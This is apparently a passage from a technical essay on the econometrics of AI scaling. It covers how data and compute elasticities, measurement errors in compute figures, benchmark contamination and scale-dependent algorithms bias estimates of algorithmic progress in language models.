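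The elasticity of 0.454 could be too high or too low for frontier models. The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data suggests a lower value for larger models, but newer recipes may have steeper slopes if their innovations favour large runs. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether k changes over time. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found such innovations because their compute was growing. Under a lasting limit on compute, developers might instead find methods that get more out of small runs, which could change the elasticity just when forecasters need it.

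## Separating the effect of data from the effect of compute

The Llama 3.1 slope comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained on the same text. Estimating the data elasticity requires the opposite comparison, between models of the same size trained on different amounts of text. Published models offer much less evidence on that. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so any two of these quantities determine the third.

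Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, and suppose that

y = λ_N ln N + λ_D ln D + efficiency

where λ_D is the data elasticity and λ_N is the corresponding response to parameters. An analyst might try to measure the effect of data by regressing capability on compute and tokens. But ln N equals ln C − ln D − ln 6, so that regression fits

y = λ_N ln C + (λ_D − λ_N) ln D + constant + efficiency

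The coefficient on tokens is now the difference between two elasticities. With compute held fixed, a developer can add text only by shrinking the model, so the coefficient can be zero or negative even when more text would improve a model of the same size. To estimate λ_D, the analyst has to use N and D as the two variables and needs models in which they vary separately.

Such models are scarce. If all developers keep tokens proportional to parameters, ln N and ln D rise together and only the sum of the two elasticities can be estimated. If a developer trains a whole family on one corpus, D does not vary and the family's slope is λ_N. D also varied little among large models before 2022. Developers trained GPT-3, Jurassic and Gopher, which have between 175 and 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG on 270 billion.

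### The Chinchilla experiments

Those token counts come from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who varied parameters and tokens separately by experiment. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In some runs they trained each size of model for four different lengths. In others they fixed compute at one of nine levels and looked for the size with the lowest loss. They then fitted the formula that Ho and colleagues later adapted:

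L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion as compute grows.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and nearly five times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher 60.0%, a difference of 0.41 log-odds after correcting for guessing. This suggests that the extra text raised the score by more than the reduction in parameters lowered it. The comparison cannot give separate elasticities for text and parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimiser and slightly altered the mix of text.

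Experiments can have omitted variables too. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this recommendation partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how strongly training adjusts the parameters at each stage. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule of the same length for every model, so they took their results for shorter training from partway through the schedule. The losses at those points were higher than they would have been with a schedule that matched the shorter training.

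### A worked example

The replication by Besiroglu and colleagues gives

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Differentiating shows that, for small changes, the loss falls by α × a/N^α per e-fold increase in parameters and by β × b/D^β per e-fold increase in tokens. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the size term is 0.160 and the data term is 0.153, so the loss falls by about 0.056 per e-fold of either. The two rates are about equal because this model is close to the compute-optimal point. Doubling parameters takes as much compute as doubling tokens, so if one reduced the loss more than the other, the developer could lower the loss by shifting compute towards it. This fit puts the optimum at around 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula implied about 70.

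Training the same model on 10 trillion tokens shrinks the data term to 0.037. Doubling the parameters would still lower the loss by 0.034, but doubling the tokens would lower it by only 0.008. The same increase in compute therefore has about four times as much effect if the developer uses it to enlarge the model. Doubling the tokens and halving the parameters, which keeps compute fixed, would raise the loss by 0.036.

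As a check on these numbers, the next table repeats the calculation with the original constants and with those in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), which refits the formula to 217 of the runs below 10²¹ FLOP. Each entry is the fall in loss for a model with 10 billion parameters.

| Fit | E | β | Doubling parameters | Doubling tokens from 200 billion | Doubling tokens from 10 trillion |
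|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.285 | 0.035 | 0.044 | 0.015 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.366 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.89 | 0.443 | 0.034 | 0.027 | 0.005 |

The fits all use the same experiments and give almost identical estimates of the effect of parameters, but their estimates of the effect of tokens differ by a factor of three at large token counts. The higher the estimate of the irreducible loss E, the less loss remains for extra text to remove, and the runs do not determine how high E is. Ten trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a recent model, is also 20 times the largest amount in the experiments.

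In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and looked for other constants that matched each set at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. When extrapolated to as much as 300 times the largest run, these fits gave compute requirements for the same loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that range exists because the standard procedure had not found the best fit. But in an artificial dataset, two fits within 1% of the best one still differed 75-fold. Outsiders often cannot check for such ambiguity, because most of the 50-odd scaling studies that Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting* omit details needed to reproduce their results.

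### Small models with long training

Because small models are cheap to run, commercial developers often train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, a practice that *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes. As a result, N no longer determines D. Meta, for example, trained its first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1 trillion tokens and the Llama 2 model of the same size on 2 trillion.

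The MMLU score rose from 35.7% to 43.8% between those two models, a gain of 0.70 log-odds from doubling the text. Within Llama 2, doubling the parameters adds about 0.45 on average. By this comparison, doubling the text helps about one and a half times as much as doubling the parameters, whereas the replicated Chinchilla formula implies that it helps half as much for a 7-billion-parameter model starting from 1 trillion tokens. Log-odds are a rough scale for scores this close to guessing, but most of the discrepancy probably comes from other improvements that Meta made between the two generations, which the comparison doesn't separate from the effect of more text.

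Long training is generally confounded with other causes of capability. Popular model sizes have stayed around 7 or 8 billion parameters while the amount of training text, D, has grown, so among small models D largely follows the date. Developers also choose long training for models they expect many people to run, and they have strong reasons to give those models their best data and methods. According to *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), distilled small models have very high ratios of tokens to parameters. A regression could therefore attribute to the extra text what the small model learned from a larger one. The data exponents discussed earlier, 0.04 and 0.37, show how far observational and experimental estimates can diverge.

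A separate intercept for each family removes some of these differences. Maia Polo and colleagues use one in a model of several underlying skills, each of which follows

skill = family intercept + β₁ ln N + β₂ ln D + β₃ (ln N × ln D)

The last term lets the benefit of text depend on model size. They estimate that reasoning depends mainly on model size and only slightly on the number of tokens, while knowledge depends strongly on both. If that is right, a shortage of text would limit some abilities much more than others, and no single data elasticity would describe them all.

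The family intercept removes most of the evidence about text along with the bias. If a family's models are all trained on one corpus, β₂ ln D is the same for each of them, and the intercept absorbs it. Such a family can still affect the estimate of β₃, because its slope on ln N is β₁ + β₃ ln D, but this evidence comes from differences in slope between families, which could have many other causes. Only families that train models of different sizes on different amounts of text provide direct evidence on β₂, and in those families the larger models often get more text.

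Maia Polo and colleagues also calculate the best way to divide a given amount of compute between model size and training data for each skill. For instruction following at 10²¹ FLOP, they find an optimum of 160 million parameters and about a trillion tokens, or 6,500 tokens per parameter. For the larger amounts of compute in their table, the recommended amount of text reaches 15 trillion tokens, the limit they set to stay within the range of their data, so these results give little information about where the true optimum lies.

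### Data quality as an omitted variable

Counting tokens treats a physics textbook and a page of spam as equal. Suppose that the effective amount of text is D × Q, where Q is its quality. If the analyst regresses capability on ln N and ln D, the estimate approaches

estimated λ_D = λ_D(1 + k/v)

where k is the covariance of ln D with ln Q and v is the variance of ln D, both after removing the part that ln N predicts. This is the same formula as for hidden algorithmic efficiency, but for data it is easier to see why the covariance could be negative. Filtering raises quality by throwing text away.

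Suppose two developers each collect 8 trillion tokens. One trains on everything. The other trains a model of the same size on only the best trillion and reaches the same score, because its text is eight times as useful per token. The analyst sees an eightfold difference in data with no difference in capability and concludes that λ_D is zero. An eightfold reduction in data is plausible. The blog post *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* credits quality filtering with a reduction of about that size for FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of educational web pages, though the figure may not hold for larger models. The covariance could also be positive, since a company with a large data team may collect more text and clean it better.

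Some observers think better data accounts for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues from experience in the field that few recent changes in architecture or optimisation had a large effect, and that better data had a much larger effect than most of them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that improvements in data quality explain most software progress.

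*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a more direct test, and its title states the conclusion. The experimenters trained models using different combinations of open model recipes and public text collections, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Pairing an old recipe with new data isolates the effect of data, which comparisons between released models cannot do. But the largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, enough for about 6 billion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, so even a very strict filter would leave plenty of text. A frontier developer needs thousands of times as much text and can't be nearly as selective, so it may benefit less from better data.

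### What 92 open models add

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, tried to measure the mix of data across existing models. They collected 92 open base models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, and left out fine-tuned versions. They recorded each model's size, number of training tokens and architectural details, such as the number of layers and the type of positional encoding (how the model represents word order). They also recorded the share of English text and the shares of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic writing.

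Many developers do not disclose the mix of data they train on. Liu and colleagues therefore had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt and used another language model to sort the texts into categories. For the models whose true share of web text was known, the share in the generated texts had a correlation of 0.92 with the true share.

They then predicted benchmark scores with decision trees, which split the models into groups by their features and can capture irregular patterns. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, on models not used to fit the trees.

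| Benchmark | Always predicting the median | Size and tokens only | All features | Reduction from added features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (predicting a missing word) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 28% |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 14% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 16% |
| MMLU (with five examples) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 11% |

Across all the benchmarks, the reduction ranged from 3% to 28%. Size and tokens account for most of the predictive accuracy, but this may understate the importance of data quality, because a decision tree can use the token count to identify a model family. All Llama 2 models have 2 trillion tokens, so a tree fitted to some of them can learn that models with this number score well, whatever the reason. If members of a family appeared both in the fitting data and among the models left out, the predictor with only size and tokens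 would already have included some of the effect of quality. A log-linear formula with the same two inputs, which can't do this as easily, had an error of 8.4 points on MMLU, more than twice that of the trees. Some of that difference must also come from real curvature in the scores.

The share of code was one of the most informative features. Models with more than about 20 to 25% code tended to do better on HumanEval and worse on language tasks, and a share of 15 to 25% seemed to balance the two. Models that generated more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Most architectural choices unrelated to size mattered little.

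Liu and colleagues describe these findings as observational. Their importance scores show how the predictor uses a feature, and a developer who changed the share of code in the training data might see a different effect. A company that trains on a lot of code usually wants a coding model and makes other choices with that goal in mind. Common choices of data and architecture also change together over time, and developers may not release models that turn out badly. The 92 models belong to a smaller number of families, whose members often share one mix of data, so they provide less independent evidence than 92 unrelated models would.

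To check two of the findings, Liu and colleagues trained models with 460 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each and varied only the data mix. The results largely matched the finding on code. More web text generally worsened performance on TruthfulQA, although a model with 50% web text had a slightly lower loss than one with 30%. These experiments make a causal reading more plausible for small models, but they do not provide a data elasticity. The tree-based method also cannot extrapolate beyond the model sizes and token counts it was fitted to.

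### What counts as more data

The Chinchilla runs used each piece of text at most once. If a developer trains on 1 trillion distinct tokens four times, the compute formula counts 4 trillion tokens, but the model learns less from the fourth pass than from the first. *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) describes how Muennighoff and colleagues extended the Chinchilla formula to repeated data. They replaced D with an effective number of tokens that depends on how many are distinct, and fitted constants for how quickly repetition loses its value.

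Synthetic text, which a language model writes or rephrases, raises D without new human writing. Its value depends partly on the model that produced it, and the usual compute figure omits the compute used to train that model, as it does with distillation. An analyst who records only total tokens will treat repeated, filtered and synthetic text as equivalent.

A forecaster worried about a shortage of text needs to know how much capability changes with the amount of distinct human-written text when developers can repeat, filter and rewrite what they have. This effect should be smaller than λ_D because developers can use those methods as substitutes for new text. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have estimated either quantity across frontier developers, who rarely publish their token counts.

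A rough substitute is to take λ_N from a family with one corpus and the ratio λ_D/λ_N from the Chinchilla formula. This assumes that capability depends on parameters and tokens only through the loss. Maia Polo and colleagues' results on reasoning and knowledge give reason to doubt that assumption. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the ratio is 1.3 with the original constants, 0.75 with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, and 0.44 with those in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*. So even with a perfect estimate of λ_N, the data elasticity would be uncertain by a factor of about three.

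## Errors in the compute figures, the scores and the choice of models

The Chinchilla researchers knew how much compute each of their runs had used. Analysts of released models often have to estimate a model's compute from hints about chips, costs or model size, and some of their figures are wrong by a factor of ten. Such errors would bias the estimated compute elasticity even if all developers used the same algorithms.

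### Random errors in compute

Suppose the recorded value of ln C equals the true value plus a random error that is unrelated to the model's true compute or its score. The estimate of γ then approaches

estimated γ = γ × s²/(s² + w²)

where s² is the variance of true ln C that the controls leave, and w² is the variance of the error. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. The errors spread the points out horizontally without moving them vertically, so the fitted line is too flat. Collecting more models does not help, as *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) points out, because the bias depends on the size of the errors relative to the true spread. Random errors in the scores only add scatter.

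Random error in the compute figures makes the estimated elasticity too small. The regression still fits the yearly gain, but only by making algorithmic progress look too fast.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* grades a compute figure as "confident" if its 90% interval extends a factor of 3 either way, "likely" if a factor of 10, and "speculative" if a factor of 31. The table shows the resulting attenuation, assuming that the errors in log compute are normally distributed and that true log compute has a standard deviation of 0.95 orders of magnitude, which matches the 1,321-fold range in Mertens and colleagues' data. The last column also assumes that fixed effects remove three quarters of the true variance but none of the error.

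| Grade of the compute figures | 90% interval | Estimated share of true γ, no fixed effects | Estimated share of true γ, fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3× | 91% | 73% |
| Likely | within 10× | 71% | 38% |
| Speculative | within 31× | 52% | 22% |

If algorithms really improve 3× a year and compute grows 4.5× a year, a regression on "confident" compute figures would estimate algorithmic progress at 3.8× a year without fixed effects and 7.9× with them.

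*Errors in Variables in Panel Data* (Griliches and Hausman, 1986) describes this problem for data that follow the same firms over time. Firms' true inputs often change slowly, so comparing each firm only with itself removes much of the real variation, while errors that are independent from year to year mostly remain. The same would happen with a developer that builds mostly large models year after year.

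Griliches and Hausman also showed how to estimate the error. If one regresses changes in the outcome on changes in the measured input, then

estimated slope = true slope × (1 − 2w²/V)

where V is the variance of the measured changes. Changes over longer periods usually have a larger V and so a smaller bias. Suppose that changes in log₁₀ compute between a developer's successive models have a variance of 0.4 and give a slope of 0.40 log-odds. Changes across two releases have a variance of 1.0 and give a slope of 0.64. Solving the two equations gives a true slope of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.1. The method assumes that the errors are independent and equally large for all models.

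Errors that a developer's models share are less harmful. If an analyst's token counts are twice the true figure for every model in a family, every compute figure in the family doubles too. The slope within the family stays the same, but the developer looks half as efficient as it is. This is another advantage of comparing models within open families, whose parameter counts are public.

Attenuation can also mask the bias from hidden algorithm quality. When both are present, the estimate approaches γ(s² + c)/(s² + w²), where c is the covariance of compute with hidden efficiency. A positive c raises the estimate and noise in the compute figures lowers it, so the two effects could cancel out.

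### How much compute did GPT-4.5 use?

Some errors are systematic. Mertens and colleagues end their frontier comparison with GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. They used a figure of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (10^27.6) from the website LifeArchitect.AI and acknowledged that the site's figures are very uncertain.

Epoch AI's figures are much lower, although they don't agree with one another. Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, a low-precision figure apparently based on the model's test scores. In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. That would be roughly 1 to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the chips ran at 30 to 50% of their peak speed. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and in September 2025 it expected GPT-4.5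 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4. *GPT-4.5*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, reports estimates of about ten times GPT-4's compute, which would be about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The next table recalculates the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 with each of these figures, keeping the slope at 0.789 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute. "Efficiency" again covers everything except compute.

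| Compute of GPT-4.5 (FLOP) | Source of the figure | Gain from scale (log-odds) | Share of total gain | Implied change in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ | Mertens and colleagues | 2.9 | 115% | 0.33× |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Same compute as Grok 4 | 2.2 | 87% | 2.6× |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | Ten times GPT-4 | 1.9 | 75% | 6× |
| 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI's list | 1.5 | 59% | 21× |

Replacing the first figure with the second cuts the contribution of scale from 2.9 to 2.2 log-odds, and the apparent loss of efficiency since Llama 2 becomes a gain. Scale then accounts for most of the improvement rather than all of it.

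Keeping the slope fixed seems reasonable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that when researchers extrapolate a scaling law from a handful of sizes, errors at the ends of the fitted range distort the extrapolation most. GPT-4.5 is at such an end, but it is only one of 809 models. When Mertens and colleagues dropped all 16 models with compute figures from LifeArchitect.AI, the results implied nearly the same slope, 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase (1.5 log-odds from scale over 1.9 orders of magnitude).

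They concluded from this check that scale remains the main driver of frontier performance. But the compute figure for the new endpoint, DeepSeek-V3, also appears to be wrong. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Epoch AI counts only the active parameters of such models, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 14.8 trillion training tokens. Mertens and colleagues list 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches a calculation with all 671 billion parameters.

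With the lower figure, compute grew about 4-fold from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3 instead of 80-fold. At the same slope, scale contributed about 0.5 of the 1.8 log-odds gained, and efficiency rose about 55-fold, so the check no longer supports their conclusion. The four contributions in their table also add up to only 1.2 log-odds, well short of the gain in the scores. Counting inactive parameters makes DeepSeek-V3 look 18 times less efficient than it was, which could help explain why DeepSeek came last among the major developers in efficiency.

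The figure for GPT-4.5 may be too high for the same reason. Interconnects guesses that the model has 5 to 7 trillion parameters, of which about 600 billion are active.

Overstating the compute of large models stretches the upper end of the compute axis, which flattens the slope in a regression. When two models are compared using a given slope, overstating the later model's compute makes the estimated contribution of scale too large and that of algorithms too small.

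### Compute figures that come from test scores

When developers disclose too little about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits curves of scores against compute for models with known compute, then finds the compute at which the curves match the model's scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

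That mistake shows the problem with using such figures in a regression. The method assumes that the model is about as efficient as those behind the curves, so an unusually efficient model gets a compute figure that is too high. This hides differences between developers and makes algorithmic progress look slower than it is. Using the figures also pulls the estimated slope towards that of the fitted curves, which may be higher or lower than the true one. Epoch AI therefore advises leaving them out of any analysis of benchmarks and compute.

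### Inputs that the compute figure omits

Even an accurate figure for the final training run can omit some of the compute that contributed to a model. Suppose a small model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP learns from the outputs of a teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. If the analyst includes the teacher's training compute, the small model's total is 101 times as high. If the developer used the same teacher for ten small models and the analyst divides the teacher's compute equally among them, the total is 11 times as high.

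Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on the question. A company that can already use the teacher needs only 10²⁴ FLOP to catch up, but a frontier developer has no stronger model to learn from. It therefore makes sense to leave out distilled models when forecasting the frontier, as Ho and colleagues did, although developers don't always say which of their models are distilled. If distillation mostly helps smaller and newer models, ignoring the teacher's compute, as Mertens and colleagues do, makes the elasticity look too low and algorithmic progress too fast.

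Reinforcement learning also makes the compute of the final run harder to interpret. According to Epoch AI, developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which can match the performance of earlier models with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Epoch AI assumes that, for OpenAI's o-series, this extra training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the base models. Omitting it would therefore change the compute figure by at most 30%, far less than the tenfold saving. In the working model, most of the gain from these early reasoning models therefore belongs to algorithms.

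That may not be true of later models. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase this post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute and pre-training compute stayed constant, the two would be equal in eight months. Leaving out post-training compute would then understate recent models' compute and overstate algorithmic progress. If the models with the most pre-training also get the most reinforcement learning relative to their size, the estimated elasticity is too high as well.

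Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41 without reasoning and 50 with it. A regression would use the same training compute for both scores. When Mertens and colleagues put the ten reasoning models back into their data, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

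### Errors in the scores

A test that measures ability weakly reduces the slope, while random noise in scores does not bias it. *AI Cartography* (2026) shows that the slope of average scores on model size is proportional to how strongly the benchmark reflects the underlying ability. Two benchmarks can therefore give different slopes even if compute improves both abilities equally. A weaker benchmark reduces the yearly gain at fixed compute by the same factor, so the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, which depends on the ratio of that gain to the slope, does not change.

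Differences in how developers run the tests can cause larger errors. *Measured or Real?* (2026) recommends comparing models only under the same prompts, because the choice of prompt affects the results. Mertens and colleagues added 87 models from a second leaderboard, where developers reported some of the scores. The 87 include the closed models and several of the largest open ones. If developers report flattering results, the slope will be too steep.

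Training on material that resembles a test is a larger concern. A developer may, for example, add many multiple-choice questions to the training data because popular benchmarks use that format. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt distinguished this practice from cheating by training on the actual test questions. They gave old and new models the same additional training on relevant tasks before testing them, and much of the newer models' advantage over older ones with similar compute disappeared.

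Such preparation mainly inflates the estimate of algorithmic progress, because it has become more common over time. Suppose it added 0.3 log-odds to the average score in the last period of Mertens and colleagues' data, enough to raise a score from 50% to 57%. Shared progress without it would then have been about 3-fold rather than 7.5-fold. The effect on the elasticity depends on whether developers prepare their large or their small models more thoroughly.

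Newer benchmarks can have a similar effect. The Artificial Analysis index gives considerable weight to tasks in which a model uses software tools. Older models do badly on these tasks partly because few developers trained their models for them in 2023.

### Which models end up in the data

Epoch AI's counts of large models cover only announced models whose training compute it can estimate. Several of the strongest closed models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no usable compute figure, whereas Epoch AI has fairly precise figures for Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. If the missing models use compute more efficiently than the large models that remain, the estimates of both the elasticity and algorithmic progress at the frontier are too low.

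Unreleased failed models have the opposite effect on the elasticity if most of them are large. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI released it anyway, but a developer could easily have shelved such a model. The remaining large models would then make extra compute look more useful than it was. If developers mostly discard weak small models instead, the estimated elasticity will be too low.

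Studies of record-setting models are especially sensitive to errors. If ten models truly used the same compute, the lowest of their compute figures would typically be 2.8 times too low if all ten were graded "confident", and nearly 9 times too low if all were graded "likely".

The catch-up estimate of 16- to 60-fold progress a year, from December 2025, is sensitive to errors in individual compute figures. Its author divided the Artificial Analysis index into capability levels and, for each level, tracked the lowest training compute of any model that had reached it so far. The 60-fold figure (57-fold before rounding) is an average across levels, weighted by the author's judgement. Early versions gave rates such as 200-fold because the compute figures for a few models were wrong.

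The method does not require an estimate of γ, so attenuation is not a problem, but a few points can determine the fitted line. At one capability level, removing a single model cuts the estimated rate from 70-fold a year to 1.15-fold. At another, Grok 3 set the starting point, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with roughly a thirteenth of the compute, according to Epoch AI's figures, a difference too large to come from a week of algorithmic progress.

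A critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the results, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for poor algorithms and later models could easily match them with less compute. The author replied that Llama 3.1 405B was close to the trend and was not the most influential model at its level. Excluding both models lowered the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold.

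The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still thought the drop was large given that only two models had been removed. The estimates for individual levels also ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The author agreed that this range made the exact number unreliable, but argued that most of the estimates were well above the older figure of 3-fold. By the end, their forecasts were close. For the year to September 2026, the author expected the compute needed to match a recent DeepSeek model to fall about 20-fold, and the critic expected it to fall about 13-fold.

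The reply answers the objection about those two models, and the median is the better summary because a few extreme slopes affect it less. Even so, 16-fold is probably too high for progress in algorithms alone. The author used each reasoning model's score at its highest effort setting and did not count the extra computation. The author also acknowledged that newer models may have been trained more on test-like material, and that the starting point can be an inefficient model if closed models are missing from the data. Distillation is a legitimate part of catching up, but the leading developers can't gain from it in the same way, so 16-fold would overstate the rate of algorithmic progress at the frontier.

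## Experiments and other sources of independent variation in compute

Hidden algorithm quality would bias the estimates even if the compute figures were accurate and the list of models were complete. The size of that bias depends on c, the covariance between log compute and u, where u is the part of a model's efficiency that its date does not predict. For c to be zero, compute has to vary for reasons unrelated to the quality of the developer's algorithms. Researchers can create such variation by training models themselves, or look for events that changed some developers' compute by accident.

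In a training experiment, the researcher sets both compute and algorithms. Training one recipe at several sizes gives its slope, as the Chinchilla experiments did for loss. Researchers can also compare the efficiency of different recipes by training them at the same size.

### Taking the modern recipe apart

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, uses experiments to check the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues inferred for 2012 to 2023. If algorithms improved that much, replacing modern components with old ones should greatly increase the compute needed for training.

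The first experiments were ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time. The base model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, and versions were compared by how much compute they needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Better placement of normalisation, the step that rescales numbers between layers, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Replacing an older optimiser with AdamW reduced it by about the same factor, rotary positional encoding by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function by a factor of 1.17. Changes to the learning-rate schedule saved less than 5%.

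These gains do not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, compared with the 3.43 expected from multiplying the individual results. They attribute the difference to the old components working well together, so one old component does more harm in a modern model than it does as part of a complete old design.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* contains a similar discrepancy. From 2019 to 2025, better text collections improved efficiency 12-fold and better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains gives 44-fold, which overestimates the total by a factor of about three.

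Small gains that overlap cannot add up to 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues therefore compared Transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading design for language models before 2017, at a range of sizes. The Transformer was 6.28 times as efficient at a loss of 5.3 but 26 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute to reach. In a later revision of the paper, the fitted curves are

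Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2/C^0.093

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7/C^0.067

where 1.9 is the irreducible loss. Setting the two losses equal shows that an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with compute C. The Transformer's advantage thus grows in proportion to C^0.39, so it becomes 2.4 times as large with every tenfold increase in compute. A Transformer with the four old components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so those components hardly affect the slope.

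The other scale-dependent change is the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size to Hoffmann and colleagues'. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this switch using Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and did not train models to measure it. Their equation gives a gain of 2.6-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ and 7-fold at 10²³. It uses the original Chinchilla constants, and with those from Besiroglu and colleagues' replication, the gain at 10²³ FLOP would be about 4-fold.

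In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, the changes together account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.2-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes contribute 2,700-fold, which is 89% of the total on a log scale. The later revision lowers the total to 3,360-fold, but the scale-dependent share is still 88%.

### When efficiency depends on compute

In the working model, y = γ(ln C + ln A), a recipe has the same efficiency A at every size. Suppose instead that a new recipe's efficiency relative to an old one follows

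ln A = a + κ ln C

where κ (kappa) measures how strongly the gain depends on scale. Capability then becomes

y = γ(1 + κ) ln C + γa

If y is the negative logarithm of the reducible loss, the slope is 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, so κ is 0.39. This means y no longer depends only on the product of compute and a separate efficiency term, and no single elasticity describes both designs. A regression on a sample containing both would give a mixture of the two slopes.

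There is also no longer a single rate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 LessWrong post, gives a simple example. Suppose developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and afterwards change only the amount of compute. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at 2025's scale as at 2018's, the method of Ho and colleagues would yield a further tenfold algorithmic gain over those seven years, although the algorithms stayed the same.

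Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with mixture-of-experts Transformers. They assume that these models have a constant twofold efficiency advantage over ordinary Transformers, so the efficiency of ever larger ones does not grow relative to that baseline, although it grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs.

Estimated efficiency gains are much smaller when compute is held fixed. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, compares two figures based on the paper's first version. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for models whose compute grew with the frontier, but only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 7 months along the frontier and every 13 months at fixed compute.

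LSTMs are a problem mainly for studies that cover long periods, such as that of Ho and colleagues. Comparisons between developers since 2022 consist almost entirely of Transformers, so this change of slope does not affect them, though newer ones may. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute, to 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. If that is right, a sample of small ordinary models and large mixture-of-experts models has the same problem as a sample of LSTMs and Transformers.

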